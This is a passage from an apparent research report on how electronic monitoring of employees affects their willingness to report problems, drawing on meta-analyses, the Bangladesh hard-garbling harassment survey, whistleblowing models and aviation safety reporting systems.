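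Distrust could also come first. Employees who distrust an organization have good reason to feel unsafe in it, and managers may monitor people they already distrust. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, cites interviews in which managers said they started monitoring when workers seemed to be slacking. A survey would then find low trust where monitoring was heavy, even if the monitoring hadn't caused it.

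Monitoring may also discourage speaking up by making people afraid of being judged. Wolff and colleagues asked 886 people to respond to scenarios about electronic monitoring at work, according to *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a summary by the researchers' university, FAU. When managers had access to the data, people felt that the monitoring invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about being evaluated, and were less willing to accept the system. Participants were reacting to imagined workplaces, and none had to decide whether to raise a concern. But their reactions fit the idea that employees worry more about who can read a record than about whether it exists.

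People have reason to be anxious if the system might misread them. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers understand and resist surveillance, one worker described software that analyzed the emotions in her phone calls. It wrongly classified her voice as angry with customers, and the reviews that followed led to more surveillance. An engineer who expects software to assess her tone might soften a message that ought to be blunt.

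Monitoring can also make people feel that they have less control over their work. The best evidence comes from meta-analyses. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples covering 17,512 people. More invasive monitoring, meaning monitoring that covered more of what people did, tracked them more individually or gave them less say over it, was associated with a lower sense of autonomy (a correlation of −0.22). The correlation between being monitored at all and autonomy was −0.12, but it was based on three studies and could have been due to chance.

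It is less certain whether a loss of autonomy makes employees speak up less. Kensbock and Stöckmann cite a 1975 experiment by Lepper and Greene in which some participants learned that a supervisor would watch them through a television camera. These participants became less interested in the task and did it worse. Someone who has lost interest in her work may stop suggesting improvements, but she might still report a fault that could hurt somebody.

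Stress is the most consistent effect of monitoring. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress, and the link appeared for every kind of monitoring they could examine. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found a correlation of 0.11. Both correlations are small, and mean that monitoring accounts for between 1% and 4% of the differences in stress between people.

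Siegel, König and Lazar found no link between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies, but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces. The difference may arise because monitoring is more stressful when it can affect someone's pay, or because it is more common in jobs that are already stressful. The German survey gives some support to the second explanation. Each additional monitoring technique in an organization was associated with 0.10 points more stress on a five-point scale, but within the same organization, workers who reported more monitoring were not reliably more stressed. Organizations that monitor heavily may therefore have other practices that cause stress.

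Employees could also say less because monitoring draws their attention away from problems. Bhave cites a survey of one company in which 80% of monitored employees thought the quantity of their work influenced their performance ratings most, while 85% of unmonitored employees thought quality was most important. An engineer whose employer counts completed tasks may not stop to ask why a test finished so quickly. Employees would then notice a smaller share of problems, an effect that a survey of silence would miss.

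### Adding up the steps

A series of weak links produces a very weak overall effect. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress. If stress had a correlation of −0.20 with voice, a number invented for this example, and were the only connection between monitoring and voice, the correlation between those two would be about −0.04. A researcher would need to survey roughly 5,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it. A sample of 100, like the one in publishing and travel, would almost certainly be too small.

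The real effect could be larger, since monitoring may also affect speaking up through trust, fear and attention. An average can also hide differences between people. Most employees have nothing dangerous to say in a typical month, and monitoring could leave their conversations unchanged while silencing the few who know about something serious. The studies in the table below could not detect this because they did not identify people who had a serious concern.

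| Study | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kensbock and Stöckmann | 100 German employees, surveyed once | Frequency of giving managers opinions | Feeling watched canceled an increase linked to digital change |
| Survey of platform employees | 351 Chinese employees, matched with supervisors | Voice | Lower with monitoring, higher with feedback |
| *Tensions in algorithmic HRM* | Food-delivery workers, qualitative | Ability to express concerns | Workers felt that they had no voice |
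| *Be Careful How You Do It* | 354 Chinese employees | Trust and psychological safety | Lower with observation, higher with interaction |
| FAU | 886 people responding to scenarios | Privacy, anxiety and acceptance | Worse when managers could see the data |
| Siegel and colleagues, German survey | Nearly 400 workers at 29 organizations, surveyed once | Stress, satisfaction and engagement | More stress, no clear link with the others |

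Neither meta-analysis includes voice as an outcome. The closest measure is what Ravid and colleagues call contextual performance, which covers contributions beyond assigned tasks, such as helping colleagues. Across nine studies, its correlation with monitoring was −0.01. This is some evidence that monitoring doesn't make people withdraw generally, but the result may not extend to voice, because criticizing a colleague is much riskier than helping one.

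### Behind the curtain in a phone factory

In a 2012 paper about what he called the transparency paradox, the management scholar Ethan Bernstein described an experiment at a very large mobile phone factory in China, where an open floor let managers see what workers were doing. Observers working on the production lines saw that employees had found better ways to do their jobs but hid them when managers were near. Hiding them took effort and meant returning to slower official methods.

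Bernstein then put curtains around some of the lines. Production on those lines rose by roughly 10–15%, and the improvement lasted. Kensbock and Stöckmann cite the experiment as evidence that privacy encourages people to experiment and solve problems.

The experiment is unusual because it changed how visible real employees were and measured their output, so its results don't depend on how anyone felt about surveillance. It is also good evidence that people hide things when they are watched. The employees hid useful things, and a manager watching the floor would have seen everyone following the rules and concluded that the rules worked.

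But higher output doesn't mean that managers heard more. A team behind a curtain could fix a fault and never mention it to anyone outside, which would help the team but leave other lines with the same fault. Workers behind the curtain could still see one another, so the experiment is better evidence about group privacy than about individual privacy. The curtains may also have raised output by reducing distractions.

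A chat channel that only her team can read might do for the engineer with the faulty test what the curtain did for the factory workers. Before she was sure enough to tell a manager, she could ask there whether anyone else had seen missing answers. If she thinks the company reads the channel, she may wait until she has proof, or ask in person and leave no record of the problem. The factory experiment makes this plausible, but its curtain blocked a manager's view of the floor, and a message log can also keep her words for years.

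### When monitoring helps

Many employers monitor staff to improve performance, and sometimes it works. Bhave studied a financial company's call center where outside assessors scored 4,207 calls over three months. An employee's score fell by 0.04 points out of 100 for each additional day since the previous assessment. Bhave estimated that employees assessed every day would score 1.2 points higher than those assessed once a month. That gain is modest, but it is not trivial because most employees had similar scores.

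At two other call centers, Bhave asked 24 supervisors how much they used electronic monitoring for each employee and how well that employee worked. Employees who were monitored more got higher ratings for performance and for helping others beyond their own duties. Ratings for this kind of help were 0.41 points higher for each additional point of monitoring on a five-point scale. Monitoring had no clear link with misconduct such as taking overly long breaks.

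These results challenge the view that monitoring makes people do only what the system measures. However, the same supervisors reported the monitoring and rated the employees, and they nearly always gave high ratings for helpfulness to the employees they rated highly for performance. Separate quality teams also scored calls, and their scores had a correlation of just 0.05 with monitoring. This link became much stronger after Bhave adjusted for the possibility that supervisors monitor weak employees more. The adjustment assumed that a supervisor's experience and willingness to trust people affect performance only through monitoring. That seems doubtful, since an experienced or trusting supervisor may get better work from people in other ways.

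Bhave suggests that employees may help others partly to impress a supervisor who is watching. If so, the finding doesn't apply to employee voice, because telling the supervisor that a new policy is harming customers may not impress them the way helping a colleague with a difficult customer does.

Monitoring has an average effect on performance close to zero across all kinds of work. Siegel, König and Lazar found a correlation of −0.01, and Ravid and colleagues found 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Laboratory studies that Bhave reviews suggest one reason, which is that monitoring tends to improve performance on simple tasks but not on complex ones, and may make complex ones harder. Working out whether a safety test is valid is closer to a complex task than to a simple one like answering routine calls.

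Monitoring can also prevent some kinds of wrongdoing. IT Business Edge's *Big Brother Brings Big Benefit and Big Questions to the Workplace* (2013) describes research from three universities in which electronic surveillance reduced theft and improved output. But Siegel, König and Lazar found slightly more counterproductive behavior, such as wasting time or mistreating coworkers, among monitored employees (a correlation of 0.09). Employers may monitor more where people already misbehave, so the correlation doesn't show that monitoring caused the behavior.

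Records can protect an honest reporter too. Suppose the engineer tells her manager that a third of the answers are missing, and the manager later denies having known. Message logs would show when she sent the warning, and access logs might show that the manager opened the test results the same day. If she then received a bad review, a year of earlier performance data could help her show that her work had not changed, which would make it easier to argue that the review was retaliation.

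Monitoring records help an employee who reports a problem only if she or an independent investigator can get them. If her manager can search the logs and she can't, the manager can look for a minor rule violation to use against her. None of the studies in this section tested whether employees report more when they know records could support their account.

### Which features of monitoring matter most

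Ravid and colleagues also compared forms of monitoring. Employees liked monitoring less and thought it less fair when it was more invasive. They responded better when they had some control over it and when the employer explained it.

| Feature of the monitoring | Correlation with attitudes | Correlation with perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|
| More invasive | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| More employee control | 0.24 | 0.26 |
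| More transparent | 0.24 | 0.22 |

These correlations are larger than the one between attitudes and the presence of monitoring, which was −0.08 and could have been due to chance. So how an employer monitors its staff seems to matter more than whether it monitors them at all. But the table covers attitudes, and there is no reliable estimate of how any of these features relates to speaking up.

Transparency about monitoring may improve employees' attitudes without making them more willing to speak up. An engineer who knows exactly which messages the company reads may appreciate its honesty but still keep her concern out of them. One manager in *It's Always a Losing Game* tracked company vehicles without telling the drivers because she believed that knowing would make them more anxious. Such secrecy works only until someone finds out, and after that employees may suspect monitoring everywhere.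 A company might do better to explain both what it monitors and what it doesn't, so that employees know where they can talk freely.

The stated purpose of monitoring probably matters, but the evidence is inconsistent. Ravid and colleagues found more negative attitudes toward monitoring meant to control performance or prevent losses such as theft (−0.20), and attitudes toward monitoring meant to help employees develop were positive on average (0.20). That positive figure came from only three studies and could be due to chance. In the German survey, seeing monitoring as helpful to their development did not protect workers from stress. In organizations where more workers saw it that way, heavy monitoring went with lower satisfaction, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

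Monitoring can be linked to stress even when it is meant to help employees by giving them feedback. Siegel, König and Lazar found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave employees feedback, compared with −0.02 when it didn't. Yet at the Chinese platform company, employees who got more feedback also tended to speak up more. Both findings could be true if feedback makes people care more about how the work is going and also worry more about their own results.

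Employers are often advised to give employees a say in monitoring. Advisory Board (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants they would be electronically monitored, then gave them a chance to cheat. Monitored participants cheated less if the administrator had treated them respectfully and paid them the reward they expected. The researchers advise employers to let staff help decide when surveillance is appropriate. The advice is sensible, but the experiment varied how fairly participants were treated and did not test whether giving them a say in the rules would have the same effect.

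People may accept monitoring more easily when they can refuse it. Human Resources Online describes a study in which more than 85% of people chose to be monitored and then behaved much more honestly. At work, though, an employee might agree because refusing would look suspicious. Her consent would then be little evidence of whether she felt free to speak up.

German works councils, which represent employees within a company, have a legal right to take part in decisions about monitoring systems. In the German survey, workers who thought their council was influential tended to be in organizations with more monitoring, and the council's influence did not reliably reduce the stress associated with it. Burdin and coauthors likewise found that, among more than 21,000 European workplaces, those with employee representation were more likely to use digital monitoring. They suggest that employees object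 less when representatives can prevent abuse. They also found that monitoring was associated with more innovation in how work was done, especially in workplaces that had representatives and where many employees had to solve unfamiliar problems. This doesn't show that employees spoke up more, but it suggests that monitoring and new ideas can coexist.

Who can see the monitoring data probably matters most to someone with a safety concern. A manager who can read an engineer's messages could learn of her concern before she is ready to raise it, and could find a reason to punish her afterwards. If only a separate security team can open them, and only for a stated reason, she has less to fear from the manager she is criticizing. The scenario study by Wolff and colleagues supports this for anxiety and acceptance, but its participants had no real manager and nothing to report. Restricting managers'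 access would probably make more people speak up, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

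## Whether a report can be traced to its author

A manager who wants to punish someone for a report first has to work out who made it. The chance of punishment, q in the rule p × B > q × L, is therefore the product of two other chances:

**q = chance that the manager identifies the reporter × chance that the manager then punishes her**

Suppose the engineer with the faulty test has a manager who would punish a quarter of the critics he could identify. If he has a 20% chance of identifying her, her chance of being punished, q, is 5%, so she speaks up under the values used earlier. If access logs and saved messages raise his chance of identifying her to 40%, q rises to 10% and she stays silent, even though the manager is no more vindictive.

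### Before the report

The engineer has probably left other traces by the time she reports the fault. She has looked into the problem and talked it over with someone, and either step can reveal that she wrote the report.

| Stage | What she might do | What could identify her |
|---|---|---|
| Looking into the problem | Open the test results, copy a log | File-access records, download alerts |
| Talking it over | Message a colleague, visit the company's lawyer | Saved messages, calendars, badge readers |
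| Filing the report | Call the hotline | Her phone number, her writing style, details that few people know |

An anonymous hotline conceals an employee's identity only in the filing itself. If an access log has narrowed the possible sources of a complaint to four people, a chat in which two of them discussed missing answers can narrow it to those two, even though the hotline has revealed nothing. An employee who foresees this may decide not to look into the problem at all.

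In Traliant's *Survey finds one in three employees would only report harassment if they* (2026), 33% of more than 2,000 US employees said they would report harassment only if they could do so anonymously. The figure is a rough guide at best, because it is based on what employees said they would do and comes from a company that sells compliance training.

### How acting on a report gives the reporter away

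An organization may expose a report's author by acting on the report, even if nobody leaks it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this problem with an organization, a manager who may misbehave, and an employee who would know if the manager did. The manager can't read the employee's report but can see whether the organization intervenes.

If the organization investigates only after a complaint, an investigation proves that the employee complained. The manager can therefore threaten to punish her if an investigator arrives. If the threat works, she stays silent, so an organization that investigates every complaint may receive none. The manager also never has to carry out a threat that works, because no investigator comes.

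Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the organization has to make investigations depend less on complaints. It might investigate 60% of the time after a complaint and 20% of the time without one. Complaining then raises the chance of an investigation by 40 percentage points, compared with 100 if the organization investigated every complaint and nothing else. A manager who carries out a threat to retaliate for an investigation will sometimes punish an employee who said nothing, so employees have less reason to keep quiet.

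Because a fall in complaints could just mean that managers are making stronger threats, the theory suggests starting with little enforcement and weakening the link between complaints and investigations until employees are willing to complain. The organization can then enforce more while keeping that link equally weak. For example, it could raise the chance of an investigation from 5% to 50% after a complaint and from 1% to 10% without one. An investigation would still be five times as likely after a complaint, so it would reveal no more about who complained than before.

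The model fits best when only one person could have complained. If 30 people saw the misconduct, a manager can infer little from an investigation about whether any one of them reported it. The model also assumes that managers make threats they are prepared to carry out, but many may just lose their temper after a complaint.

### Putting noise into the answers

Surveys can offer similar protection. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, in which chance partly determines each person's answer. In one version, the respondent rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a one or a two, and otherwise tells the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or the result of the roll.

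A frightened person can still ignore the die and say "no". A manager could also tell everyone to do so, and then anyone who said "yes" would stand out. Hard garbling avoids these problems by having the survey system randomly change a set share of "no" answers to "yes" and leave every "yes" unchanged. The system will therefore record some "yes" answers even if every employee says "no".

Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, tested both methods in laboratory experiments. Hard garbling produced better information than direct questions, as they had predicted. Randomized response did too, although they had expected it to offer no improvement. In the 2019 version, they reported that participants moved toward the predicted behavior when they could learn from what others had done. Randomized response may therefore work in a single survey but fail when a company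 repeats it every quarter.

### Two garment factories in Bangladesh

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory, at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. The researchers wanted to study a real organization whose workers had reason to fear their bosses, and the company's senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. Interviewers phoned workers from two of its plants outside working hours and surveyed 2,245 of them, 63% of those they tried to reach. Most of the rest never answered the phone. About 81% of the workers were women, and 93% of managers were men.

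Interviewers asked workers whether their supervisor had done anything on each list to them in the past year, and workers answered "yes" or "no" without saying which item applied. The lists covered threats, physical harassment such as slapping, and sexual harassment, from sexual remarks to forced sexual favors.

The researchers randomly varied three features of the survey:

- About half the workers answered directly. The others heard that the system would record at least one in five responses as "yes", so nobody who said "yes" would be the only one.
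- Some interviewers spent extra time chatting about family and hobbies to build trust.
- Some interviewers did not ask for the worker's production team or supervisor's name.

Hard garbling had by far the clearest effect. Compared with the standard survey, it raised reports of threats by 4.5 percentage points from 9.9% (a 45% increase), physical harassment by 4.4 points from 1.5% (290%), and sexual harassment by 4.8 points from 1.8% (271%). The table pools all the direct surveys and all the garbled ones, after removing the "yes" answers the system had added. It also shows how many workers the company would have heard from through its own channels, judging by what workers told the interviewers.

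| Share of workers reporting | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the company's own channels | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| When asked directly | 8.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| With hard garbling | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |

If the garbled answers are honest, direct questions missed about two thirds of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to disclose under garbling, and about a third of the threats. The company's own channels would have missed roughly three quarters or more of each of the three. Some workers may have kept quiet even with garbling, so the true rates could be higher.

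A 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers had already suggested that some victims keep quiet about harassment. About 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it. That gap alone doesn't show how many victims kept quiet, because several people can witness the same incident.

### How strong the evidence is

The large percentage increases start from very few people. About 400 workers took the standard survey, and 1.5% of them is about six people. A few more admissions on that survey would have made the 290% increase much smaller, so the increase of 4.4 percentage points is a better guide.

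That figure is also uncertain, though hard garbling very probably helped. In 2024 slides about the experiment, Boudreau and colleagues used the more cautious calculation they had planned before collecting the data. By that calculation, reports of physical harassment and of sexual harassment could each have risen by anywhere from about one to a little over eight percentage points.

Confusion doesn't seem to explain the result. About 9% of the workers in the garbled surveys incorrectly answered at least one of two questions about the method. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all those workers as having said "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

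A harder objection is that workers in the garbled surveys may have felt safer only because interviewers told them the system made it safe to report an issue, and not because of the random answers. The researchers point out that every worker heard strong promises of confidentiality before agreeing to take part. They also asked everyone directly whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and workers who had just heard about garbling were no more likely to say "yes". If hearing about garbling had made them trust the interviewers more, they might have said "yes" more often. But a question about leave is less frightening than one about sexual harassment, so extra trust might have made little difference to their answers.

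Leaving out the team and supervisor should also have made answers harder to trace, but it had no clear effect on reports of threats or sexual harassment, and there is only weak evidence that it increased reports of physical harassment. This suggests that making answers harder to trace does not always lead people to speak up. One possible reason is that the company had supplied the phone numbers, so workers knew that the interviewers could identify them even without the team and supervisor. Reports tended to be highest when the researchers combined garbling with the other two measures, but the combined effect was clearly larger than the sum of the separate effects only for threats.

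Garbling raised reports of threats by about 12 percentage points among men and 3 among women. Chatting may have encouraged women to report sexual harassment but made men more guarded, perhaps because all the interviewers were women.

*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main result held up in a separate community survey and in a pilot study. The same research group ran both. The paper is a plan for a larger trial with 5,377 workers in three to five factories. The trial compares direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%, and gives all workers security assurances that are as similar as possible. If the original effect came from reassurance, it should shrink in this trial. The trial was still incomplete when Boudreau updated its registration in January 2026.

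All these workers answered a confidential survey, and the company received only totals. Their answers are closer to actual reports than answers to a hypothetical question would be, but nobody had to make an accusation that would start an investigation.

### What a recorded "yes" means

Because the researchers know how many "no" answers the system changes, they can estimate how many people really said "yes":

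**true share = (share recorded as "yes" − garbling rate) ÷ (1 − garbling rate)**

If the system changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes" and 28% of all recorded answers are "yes", the true share of "yes" answers is (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 10%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers answer "yes" when asked if they have a complaint about their manager, and 900 answer "no". The system changes 180 of the "no" answers to "yes", so it records 280 "yes" answers. Only 100 are genuine, so a recorded "yes" has a 36% chance of being real. A manager who stole the records would still learn something, because the chance that a worker recorded as "yes" had complained would rise from 10% to 36%. But if he punished everyone recorded as "yes", nearly two thirds of them would not have complained about him.

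The company loses the same certainty as the manager, and it loses the most when few people have something to report or when the system changes many answers.

| Workers who really say "yes" | Chance that a recorded "yes" is genuine, 1% garbling | Chance that a recorded "yes" is genuine, 20% garbling |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 9% |
| 10% | 92% | 36% |
| 30% | 98% | 68% |

A 1% rate would be far more useful to the company if it encouraged people as much as 20% does. It might encourage them as much, because someone who saw a leaked record might know that the system had changed some answers but not how many. If workers understand the difference between the rates, they should report more at 20%.

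A company can't fairly dismiss a supervisor over a record that is probably false. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, suggests milder responses, such as sending the supervisor to a training seminar, reviewing their work more thoroughly, or moving the worker to another team. Dismissal would require further investigation. Garbling is therefore better suited to finding out how common a problem is than to stopping a particular offender.

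In Bangladesh, the totals alone were useful. The researchers estimated that 72% of production teams had at least one worker who reported threats, and 40% had at least one who reported sexual harassment. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers suggested that changing managers' behavior might be cheaper for the company than firing every offender.

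The researchers also concluded that victims were often isolated, because only 8% of teams with one worker reporting sexual harassment had a second. They warned that a company that waits for several complaints before acting would miss most cases. But their estimate used an average of only seven workers per team, and teams averaged 53 members. If 7.7% of a team that size had been sexually harassed, it would have about four victims, and a sample of seven would usually miss most of them. The data therefore don't show that most victims were alone, though the warning may still be right because victims who don't know about one another can't easily coordinate.

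### Surveillance and the public

Research on the general public gives some idea of how surveillance affects what people look up and discuss. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, showing how widely the National Security Agency monitored internet use. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Monthly views fell from about 3 million just before the disclosures to about 2.2 million within two months.

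These are records of what people did, and reading an encyclopedia is legal. However, everyone learned of the surveillance at about the same time, so it is hard to rule out other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier may have raised interest in terrorism, which would then have declined anyway. Penney compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller decline in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. But Sören Preibusch concluded in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) that the public had hardly changed how it protected its privacy. People may avoid a few sensitive topics without changing their other habits.

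In a 2016 experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the National Security Agency monitors online activity. She then showed participants an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. People who felt watched were less willing to express a view they thought was unpopular, but mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. This is weaker than a general chilling effect, and effects that depend on several conditions at once are the kind most likely to be due to chance. The study also had only about 250 participants and measured only what they said they would do.

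Journalists' sources are closer to the engineer's position because they have information that someone else wants to keep secret. For *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed 46 US journalists, many of whom covered national security. The journalists said sources had become reluctant to talk, even about unclassified matters, and that they themselves now relied more on in-person meetings and disposable phones. The government was also prosecuting more people for leaks then, so sources may have feared prison more than surveillance itself. The two fears are hard to separate, since phone and email records can help prosecutors find a source.

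A broader survey suggests a smaller effect. In a survey of investigative journalists that the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 14% said that worries about surveillance had kept them from pursuing a story or contacting a source in the past year. The survey couldn't count sources who never approached a journalist.

### The limits of anonymity

Anonymity is weakest in small teams, where the content of a report may identify its author. If only an engineer and one colleague understand how a test counts missing answers, a complaint about the count has two possible authors. The engineer could make her complaint vaguer, but then an investigator may not find the fault.

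Garbling doesn't solve this problem. In a team of ten where nobody complains, a system that independently changes each "no" with a 20% chance will record three or more "yes" answers about a third of the time, so the company would learn very little from seeing three. The researchers in Bangladesh reduced this noise by assigning exactly two changes to every ten consecutive responses. But more precise totals give each worker less protection. If a manager knows that the system can add only two "yes" answers, a third proves that someone complained.

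The employee also has to trust whoever runs the system. In the factory survey, interviewers heard the real answers and typed in codes that hid them. One interviewer didn't follow the procedure, and the researchers discarded all 101 of that person's interviews. Garbling also doesn't protect an engineer who answers the survey on a company laptop if monitoring software captures her screen before the system changes her answer.

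Anonymous reports are harder to follow up on. An investigator may need to know which version of a faulty test was used or who else saw the results, and can't ask a caller who left no way to reach her. A hotline can give callers a code for exchanging further messages, but each message could reveal who they are. Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. If the caller later receives a bad review, she would have to show that her manager knew or suspected she had made the report.

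False reports are the other common worry, because someone who can't be identified risks little by lying. In Bangladesh, the researchers looked for signs that ambitious workers had accused innocent supervisors in order to replace them. Factories usually expect supervisors to have at least eight years of schooling, so if this were happening, workers with that much schooling should have reacted more strongly to garbling. They didn't consistently do so. But the accusations had no consequences for any particular supervisor, so workers had little to gain by lying. The company hoped eventually to link workers' feedback to managers' incentives, which would give workers more reason to lie. In the laboratory experiments, false accusations slightly biased the results.

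Harsher penalties may not make accusations more reliable. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an abuser who faces severe punishment if convicted. After harming one person, the abuser becomes more reluctant to harm another, because a second victim could support the first one's accusation. Each potential accuser is also more willing to come forward if others will too. Victims are then likely to be alone when they most need others to come forward with them, and reports can become almost useless for telling who is guilty. Pei and Strulovici propose remedies that include a lighter punishment.

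The planned trial in Bangladesh includes a more direct check for false reports. Interviewers will ask workers about fatal accidents at their company, both directly and with garbling, and the researchers will compare the answers with newspaper reports. If garbling leads workers to report deaths that never happened, it is probably also producing some false reports of harassment.

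## Closely watched workplaces that rely on reports: aviation, nuclear power and government

If an airliner strays from its assigned altitude, radar and the flight recorder show which aircraft it was, and the airline knows who was flying. Pilots still report their own mistakes in large numbers. Nuclear plants and government agencies that handle secrets also watch their staff closely and depend on them to report hazards, but the results there are more mixed. Nobody has run an experiment on monitoring in these workplaces, but they are the nearest available comparison to an AI lab that guards its model weights.

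### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at all the other airlines.

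The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a program to collect reports of such incidents. It asked NASA to run the program because it recognized that people would be reluctant to trust the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. NASA has run the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since April 1976.

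NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a reporting process that is confidential but not anonymous. The reporter writes her name and address on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then removes all identifying details, returns the strip to the reporter and destroys the original. Analysts can therefore ask follow-up questions, which an anonymous hotline often rules out, and the reporter keeps the strip as proof that she filed.

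A pilot may need that proof if the FAA learns of her mistake some other way, for instance from a controller. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of the rules during the previous five years.
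- She sent her report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

The FAA also promises not to use a qualifying report, or anything derived from it, for discipline, according to NASA (2021). These protections limit the regulator, but they don't stop an airline from disciplining a pilot over evidence it obtained elsewhere.

### Flight recorders alongside reports

Many airlines also run flight-data monitoring. After a flight, software searches the aircraft's recorded data for anything outside set limits, such as an approach that was too fast. In a typical US program, most people who analyze the data can't see who was flying. A "gatekeeper", usually from the pilots' union, can link a flight to its crew and ask them what happened. FAA rules bar the agency from using data from approved programs to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

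A recorder shows what an aircraft did but often not why. One of NASA's 2023 alerts concerned two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while they wait. Pilots were using one chart and controllers the other. Recorded data might have shown an aircraft turning the wrong way, but someone had to compare the charts to find the cause.

Monitoring can prompt people to report. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, notes that many monitoring programs give pilots incentives to send their airline a written account when flight data may have triggered an alert. It adds that the FAA had not explicitly settled what effect significant flight-data findings have on immunity under NASA's reporting system, which might influence what pilots tell NASA.

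The rule p × B > q × L assumes that silence does the employee no harm, but a pilot whose mistake is on radar may be penalized if she doesn't report it. Suppose that a penalty would do her 100 units of harm, and that filing a report, which would protect her from the penalty, would do her 5 units of harm in lost time and embarrassment. If the FAA has a 2% chance of finding out without her report, the expected harm from silence is 2, less than the 5 from reporting, so she says nothing. If radar raises that chance to 40%, the expected harm is 40, and she reports.

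This argument applies only to people who report their own mistakes and gain protection by doing so. An employee who notices someone else's mistake usually risks nothing by staying silent. Monitoring gives her no new reason to speak, and it may help the person she criticizes identify her.

### How much of the growth in reports is candor

NASA received about 400 reports a month when the program began and about 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports in total. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics.

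| Year | Reports to NASA |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

The 39% drop in reports in 2020 almost certainly reflects the pandemic, which grounded much of the world's fleet, rather than a sudden fall in people's willingness to report. Air traffic has grown far less than twentyfold since 1976, so traffic alone can't explain the long-term rise in reports. But people can now file online, and some airlines' safety programs forward reports to NASA electronically. Several people may also report the same event. SKYbrary advises caution about statistical claims based only on the number of reports NASA receives.

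In 2000, people in Danish aviation worried that fear of punishment was keeping staff from reporting when aircraft came too close together. The next year, parliament passed a law that made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that people who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline for what they report. The immunity excludes accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller must also report it to be immune.

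At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, reports go into a locked compartment that only incident investigators can open. The investigators also collect radar and voice recordings, so they don't have to rely on the reporter's memory. They may give managers the reporter's name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about competence. Anyone else who reveals it commits an offense. The employer may still require a controller to retrain or stop working certain positions, but not as punishment.

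In ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark told an international aviation conference that reports about flight operations had risen by more than 75%. The authorities received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% concerned air traffic control, including many events of a type that people had not reported before.

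Some of this increase probably reflects greater candor, but the reform also made failing to report punishable by a fine and added new categories of report. The figure for flight operations is the most useful, because pilots had filed similar reports under the old system. But it can't show whether pilots reported more because they were less afraid to do so or because they feared being punished for staying silent. The duty to report would probably have achieved less if prosecutors could still have used the reports.

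Dekker and Laursen write that reporting falls sharply, and sometimes stops, when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who reported. Such a sudden fall is hard to attribute to changes in traffic or new reporting forms, so it is further evidence that confidentiality matters. Regulators may also be too quick to credit candor when reports increase. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025 and attributes the growth since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture, though commercial traffic grew as well.

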